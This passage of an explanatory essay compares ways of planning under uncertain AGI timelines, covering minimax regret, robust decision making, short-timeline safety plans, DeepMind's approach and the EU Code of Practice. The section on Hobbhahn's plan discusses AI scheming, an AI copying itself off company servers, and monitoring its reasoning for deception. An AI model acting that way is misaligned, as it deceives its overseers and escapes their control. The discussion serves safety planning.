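Planners who won't accept any figure for *p* can still compare plans by *regret*, which is how much more a plan loses in a scenario than the best available plan would have lost. In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed that people without probabilities could choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest, a rule called *minimax regret*.

If progress is ordinary, plan A is best and loses nothing, so each plan's regret equals its loss. In a take-off, plan C is best and loses 20, so each plan's regret is its loss minus 20.

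| | Regret if progress is ordinary | Regret if AI takes off | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plan A | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Plan B | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Plan C | 40 | 0 | 40 |

Under minimax regret, the ministry again picks plan B, this time without using any odds. It would make the same choice if everyone knew that take-off had only a 2% chance, even though the expected loss would then be 2 for plan A and 5.5 for plan B. Minimax regret is useful when people can't agree on the odds, but wasteful when they have good evidence that the extreme case is very unlikely.

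The ordinary meaning of "regret" can cause confusion here. In Wiblin's interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord, a researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, lists choosing the plan that minimises regret as a common mistake, but he means the feeling of regret. People avoid long projects because they imagine feeling like a "chump" if AI makes their work obsolete just before they finish. The formal rule for minimising regret also counts the regret of giving up on a project that would have succeeded.

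### Robust decision making

Two scenarios are rarely enough for a real decision. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper, Steven Bankes and others at RAND developed a method called *robust decision making*, which looks for plans that do reasonably well across a very wide range of futures. It works roughly like this:

1. Planners agree on their goals and on the plans they could adopt. They also list the things they are unsure about, with a wide range for each.
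2. A computer model calculates how a plan would do in hundreds or thousands of combinations of these uncertain factors.
3. Analysts search the results for what the failures have in common.
4. The planners change the plan to cope with those conditions and test it again.
5. They compare the improved plans and decide which trade-offs to accept.

RAND researchers used the method with a water agency in Southern California. They found that its existing plan became very expensive mainly when rainfall fell sharply, climate change cut imported water more than expected, and less rain soaked into the ground. The agency could then plan for that combination without first agreeing on a climate forecast.

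The labour ministry might use a computer to vary the date of take-off and the time needed to build the payment system. If the system takes two years to build and take-off comes after one, plan B loses 105, the full damage plus the money spent on an unfinished system. This is more than plan A loses. Analysts would notice that plan B fails mainly when take-off comes early, and the ministry could add a stopgap that pays people through the existing tax records. An official who wrote out the story step by step, as in scenario scrutiny, might notice the same problem, but the computer can also find harmful combinations that nobody thought to write about.

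Analysts can first identify the conditions that make a plan fail, then calculate a break-even probability for those conditions. Officials can then judge whether the actual probability is higher.

### Who writes the list?

Critics of these methods usually object that the answer depends on which scenarios are on the list. If the ministry leaves out take-off, it will count only the regrets for ordinary progress and pick plan A. Someone can also rule out plan B by adding a scenario. Suppose an opponent of the payment system proposes one in which criminals break into it and steal £90 billion. Plan A loses nothing in that scenario, while plans B and C lose 90 each. The largest regrets are now 80 for A and 90 for each of the others, so the ministry should pick A. Minimax regret ignores probabilities, so the result is the same even if the theft is a thousand times less likely than take-off.

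Published sets of scenarios have the same weakness. CFG tries to reduce it by giving each of its five scenarios two endings. In one ending of "Plateau", a scenario in which AI progress stalls, cybercrime rises but large companies and essential services have strong defences. In the other, progress suddenly resumes, a research collective breaks the safeguards on a freely available model, and hackers use uncensored versions of it to cripple shops and local governments with ransomware. A minister who saw only the mild ending would have much less reason to pay for better defences.

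A defender of robust decision making can reply that a computer search over thousands of futures depends much less on any one of them. The assumptions are also written down, so critics can add their own and rerun the search. Calculating expected losses doesn't avoid the problem either, because a forecaster who has never thought of the theft effectively gives it a probability of zero.

This reply is only partly convincing. The computer can combine only the factors that someone put into the model, and someone still has to choose their ranges. If the ranges are wide enough, every plan will fail in some scenario. Rough odds can help. If take-off has a 14% chance, plan B has a lower expected loss than plan A as long as the theft has less than about a 6% chance. The ministry's security staff may well be confident that the chance of theft is below 6%, even if they couldn't say whether it is 1% or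 0.01%.

### A plan for AGI by 2027

People who work on AI safety face a similar choice about their own time and money. They have to consider both how likely AGI is to arrive at each date and how much their efforts would achieve if it did, which Forethought calls *leverage*. Someone who gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving within five years should focus on that case only if their work would achieve more than four times as much in it as in the other 80% of futures. Someone who gives it a 50% chance should focus on that case if their work would achieve even slightly more in it.

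In January 2025, Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, asked what safety researchers would do if AGI came very soon. In *What's the short timeline plan?* (Hobbhahn, 2025), he imagines an AI company that says it will build AGI by 2027 and carry out any safety plan he proposes that delays the company by no more than three months. He wanted to be able to give the best possible answer, and didn't think any published answer was nearly good enough.

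Hobbhahn's exercise is both a forecast and a stress test. His median estimate for when AI could replace a top researcher at an AI company was 2027, but he was deliberately cautious about everything else, assuming that safety research would produce no major breakthroughs, governments would pass no major new laws or treaties, and nobody would be willing to stop racing.

Under those assumptions, he thinks a plan must achieve at least two things. The company has to protect its model well enough that neither foreign spies nor the AI itself can copy it off the company's computers. And the first AI that greatly speeds up safety research must not be successfully *scheming* (secretly working towards its own goals). If both conditions hold, the company can use that AI to make the next one safe.

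Much of Hobbhahn's plan improves on existing methods. He thinks companies should keep AI systems reasoning in language that people can read, and use other programs to check that reasoning for signs of deception. In case this fails, they should also have safeguards that would work even if the AI were scheming. To keep the reasoning readable, Hobbhahn would accept double the cost for ordinary uses of AI and up to five times the cost for high-stakes ones. He admits that this fits badly with a company that won't wait more than three months.

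Hobbhahn argues that people who expect AGI later should still give his scenario a chance of more than 10%, and that there should therefore be a plan for it. Whether this follows depends on what the plan requires. Writing one takes a few researchers a few weeks, so it would be worthwhile even if the scenario were much less likely. But a company might reasonably want better evidence before paying twice as much to run every AI system.

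In the comments on *What's the short timeline plan?*, one reader objected that Hobbhahn had assumed governments wouldn't act in time. A plan for 2027 could instead aim to get the US government to supervise AI companies, slow the race and improve security. Governments sometimes move quickly after a shock, as the US did when it passed the Patriot Act after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The commenter still thought Hobbhahn's assumption was reasonable. But if every plan made this assumption, nobody would be ready to take advantage of a government's sudden interest.

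### Does effort matter most if AGI comes soon?

Some people go further than Hobbhahn and argue that most AI safety work should focus on early arrival, even if later arrival is more likely. They assume that the early case is neglected, so each extra researcher makes a large difference, whereas by 2040 many more people will be working on the problem. They also assume that the early case is tractable, because researchers can work on AI systems much like the ones that will matter. The risk of an AI takeover is also probably higher if AGI comes soon, so there is more risk to remove.

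People who favor planning for the extreme case can add that the two possible mistakes aren't equally bad. Researchers who prepare for AGI in 2028 can reuse much of their work to prepare for 2035 if it doesn't come by then, but if they prepare for 2035 and it comes in 2028, they can't go back and prepare sooner.

Forethought's Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor challenged this argument in January 2026. They compared futures in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They accept that the early case is neglected and that takeover is more likely in it. But preventing a takeover is only as valuable as the future that follows, and they think people had overlooked how much that future's value might vary with when automation happens.

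To compare the dates, they assumed that no AI takeover happens and estimated the chance of a nearly ideal future. These are Taylor's figures, where each row assumes that the things in the rows above went well:

| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No tiny group seizes almost all power | 76% | 80% | 75% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| Enough people with good values have influence | 57% | 65% | 55% |
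| Those people think and bargain well | 50% | 55% | 40% |
| All four | 21% | 27% | 16% |

(The note gives 14% for 2045, but the four figures multiply to 16%.)

The future looks worse after an early arrival mainly because a few people are more likely to seize power, and after a late arrival mainly because authoritarian countries, particularly China, are likely to have more influence. MacAskill's estimates are far more pessimistic, at 4.4% for 2027 and 6.8% for 2035, but the ratio between them is similar. By these numbers, reducing the risk of a takeover by one percentage point does 30% to 50% more good if AI research is automated in 2035 than if it is automated in 2027.

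MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers who can start immediately should probably focus on scenarios where advanced AI arrives early. They think the case for this is weaker for funders, because nobody can usefully spend tens of billions of dollars on new projects in two years. More time would also let the field grow. The effective altruism movement, which produces much of this work, has grown by about 10% to 25% a year. If that continued from 2027 to 2035, its resources would be two to six times as large. Governments would probably be spending more by then too, so each extra pound would do less. MacAskill and Taylor tentatively suggest that people trying to improve the future in ways other than preventing AI takeover should plan for dates nearer 2045.

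The percentages are too rough to rely on heavily. MacAskill and Taylor say they might have ranked the early case first if they had made their estimates on a different day. Their stronger point is that having few people working on early arrival isn't enough to show that this work does the most good. A funder and a researcher can agree on every probability and still sensibly prepare for different dates.

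### Planning across a wide range of dates

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody should plan around a single date. He gives 2038 as his median for AI that could take over the world and is at least doubling the speed of scientific progress, and his 80% range runs from three to a hundred years away. He points out that even Kokotajlo, who is known for short timelines, has a wide distribution. It implied a 28% chance that AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would arrive during the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. Under that distribution, someone who prepared only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong one.

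Ord thinks governments neglect early arrival and should do much more to hedge against it. He suspects the AI safety community may err the other way, by betting on early arrival rather than merely hedging against it. He warns both groups against treating uncertainty as permission to pick a convenient date. In Wiblin's interview, he compares the situation to a town near a volcano that might erupt within a year or not for ten. The town needs an evacuation plan now because it can't build defences in a year, but it should also start on the defences because it may have time to finish them.

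Ord's case for slow projects is partly arithmetic. A book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have any influence. If there is a 20% chance that transformative AI comes first, the book keeps 80% of its expected value, so it is still the better choice if it would otherwise do more than 1.25 times as much good as a quick project. With a 50% chance, it would have to do more than twice as much good. Ord accepts that work done now is worth more because so few people are doing it. If this tripled the value of the quick project, the book would have to do nearly four times as much good as the quick project's original value, even at Ord's 20% odds.

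Ord believes that some slow projects easily clear that bar. In 2009, he and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have joined. But he is judging this example in hindsight. Most new organisations don't grow like that, and a researcher deciding whether to found one has to count the likely failures too. Ord's argument assumes that slow work is tractable enough for a few large successes to make up for the failures.

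Late arrival also calls for different plans. Ord thinks that by 2035 the leading AI companies, the US government and the technology itself could all have changed, and mass unemployment might have made strict regulation popular. A safety plan that depends on knowing the right people at today's companies could be useless by 2035, even if it would work very well in 2028.

Ord, MacAskill and Taylor largely agree that different people should prepare for different dates, so the practical dispute is about how many people should prepare for each. On the evidence so far, it makes sense for people who can test and secure current AI systems to concentrate on the next few years, because their skills are useful now and much of their work will still be useful later. It makes less sense to tell a student or a foundation to do the same. The case for preparing for early arrival would be much stronger if researchers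 showed that doing so rarely leaves people worse off when AI arrives later, but nobody seems to have measured this.

### Google DeepMind's approach to uncertain timelines

Google DeepMind has written this kind of hedge into its safety research. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) includes an "uncertain timelines assumption" that "a broad range of timelines, notably including short timelines, are plausible". The paper counts a timeline as short if Exceptional AGI, roughly an AI as good as the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, arrives before 2030.

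The paper supports the assumption by citing widely varying forecasts and the general difficulty of predicting technology. It distinguishes safety research that could take many years to produce results but might bring larger benefits from research that produces "anytime mitigations that can be applied whenever necessary". It concludes that, because AGI might come soon, companies need an "anytime" safety approach that is ready to put in place.

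For DeepMind, planning for AGI before 2030 is close to a plan B. The company doesn't have to believe AGI will come that soon to want such a plan, and it doesn't have to abandon its slower research. However, assuming that AGI might come before 2030 doesn't tell the company how to divide its staff between the plan and the slower research. A manager who gives short timelines a 5% chance and one who gives them a 60% chance could both accept the assumption and set very different budgets.

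### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Union asks companies for both scenarios and forecasts. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes how companies can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers "systemic risks", which are large-scale dangers from the most advanced models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects companies to test and secure those models.

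Under Measure 2.2, companies that sign the code "will develop appropriate systemic risk scenarios" for each systemic risk they identify. The number of scenarios and their level of detail must also be appropriate. Companies must then analyse each risk, which includes modelling and estimating it, so describing what might go wrong is not enough. The measure doesn't specify any extreme case that they must include.

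The forecasts come under Measure 1.1. Each company sets risk tiers and describes the safeguards it would need at each one. It must also give "estimates of timelines when Signatories reasonably foresee that they will have a model" above the highest tier its existing models have reached. The estimates "may consist of time ranges or probability distributions" and can draw on surveys and combined forecasts. Companies must justify their estimates and state their assumptions and uncertainties. METR (2025) has published a template for companies' safety frameworks that draws mainly on the code and gives these estimates their own section.

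Putting the forecast next to the list of safeguards is a good idea because it shows a company whether it has enough time to build them. Suppose the company estimates a 10% chance of reaching the next tier within six months and a 50% chance within a year, and the safeguards for that tier take nine months to build. If it starts today, there is roughly a 30% chance that the dangerous model will be ready before the safeguards. If it waits three months because the median date is a year away, the chance rises to 50%. A company that reported only the median could miss this. The provision on estimates allows a full probability distribution but doesn't require one, and it sets no limit on the acceptable chance of being late.

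Signatories must also give the EU's AI Office unredacted access to their frameworks and reassess them at least once a year after releasing a model. The AI Office could therefore collect dated forecasts from several companies and compare them with what happened. This would start to build the track record that AI forecasting lacks, though the companies' estimates may not be neutral. Predicting a later date gives a company less reason to pay for safeguards now, while predicting an early date may help it impress investors.
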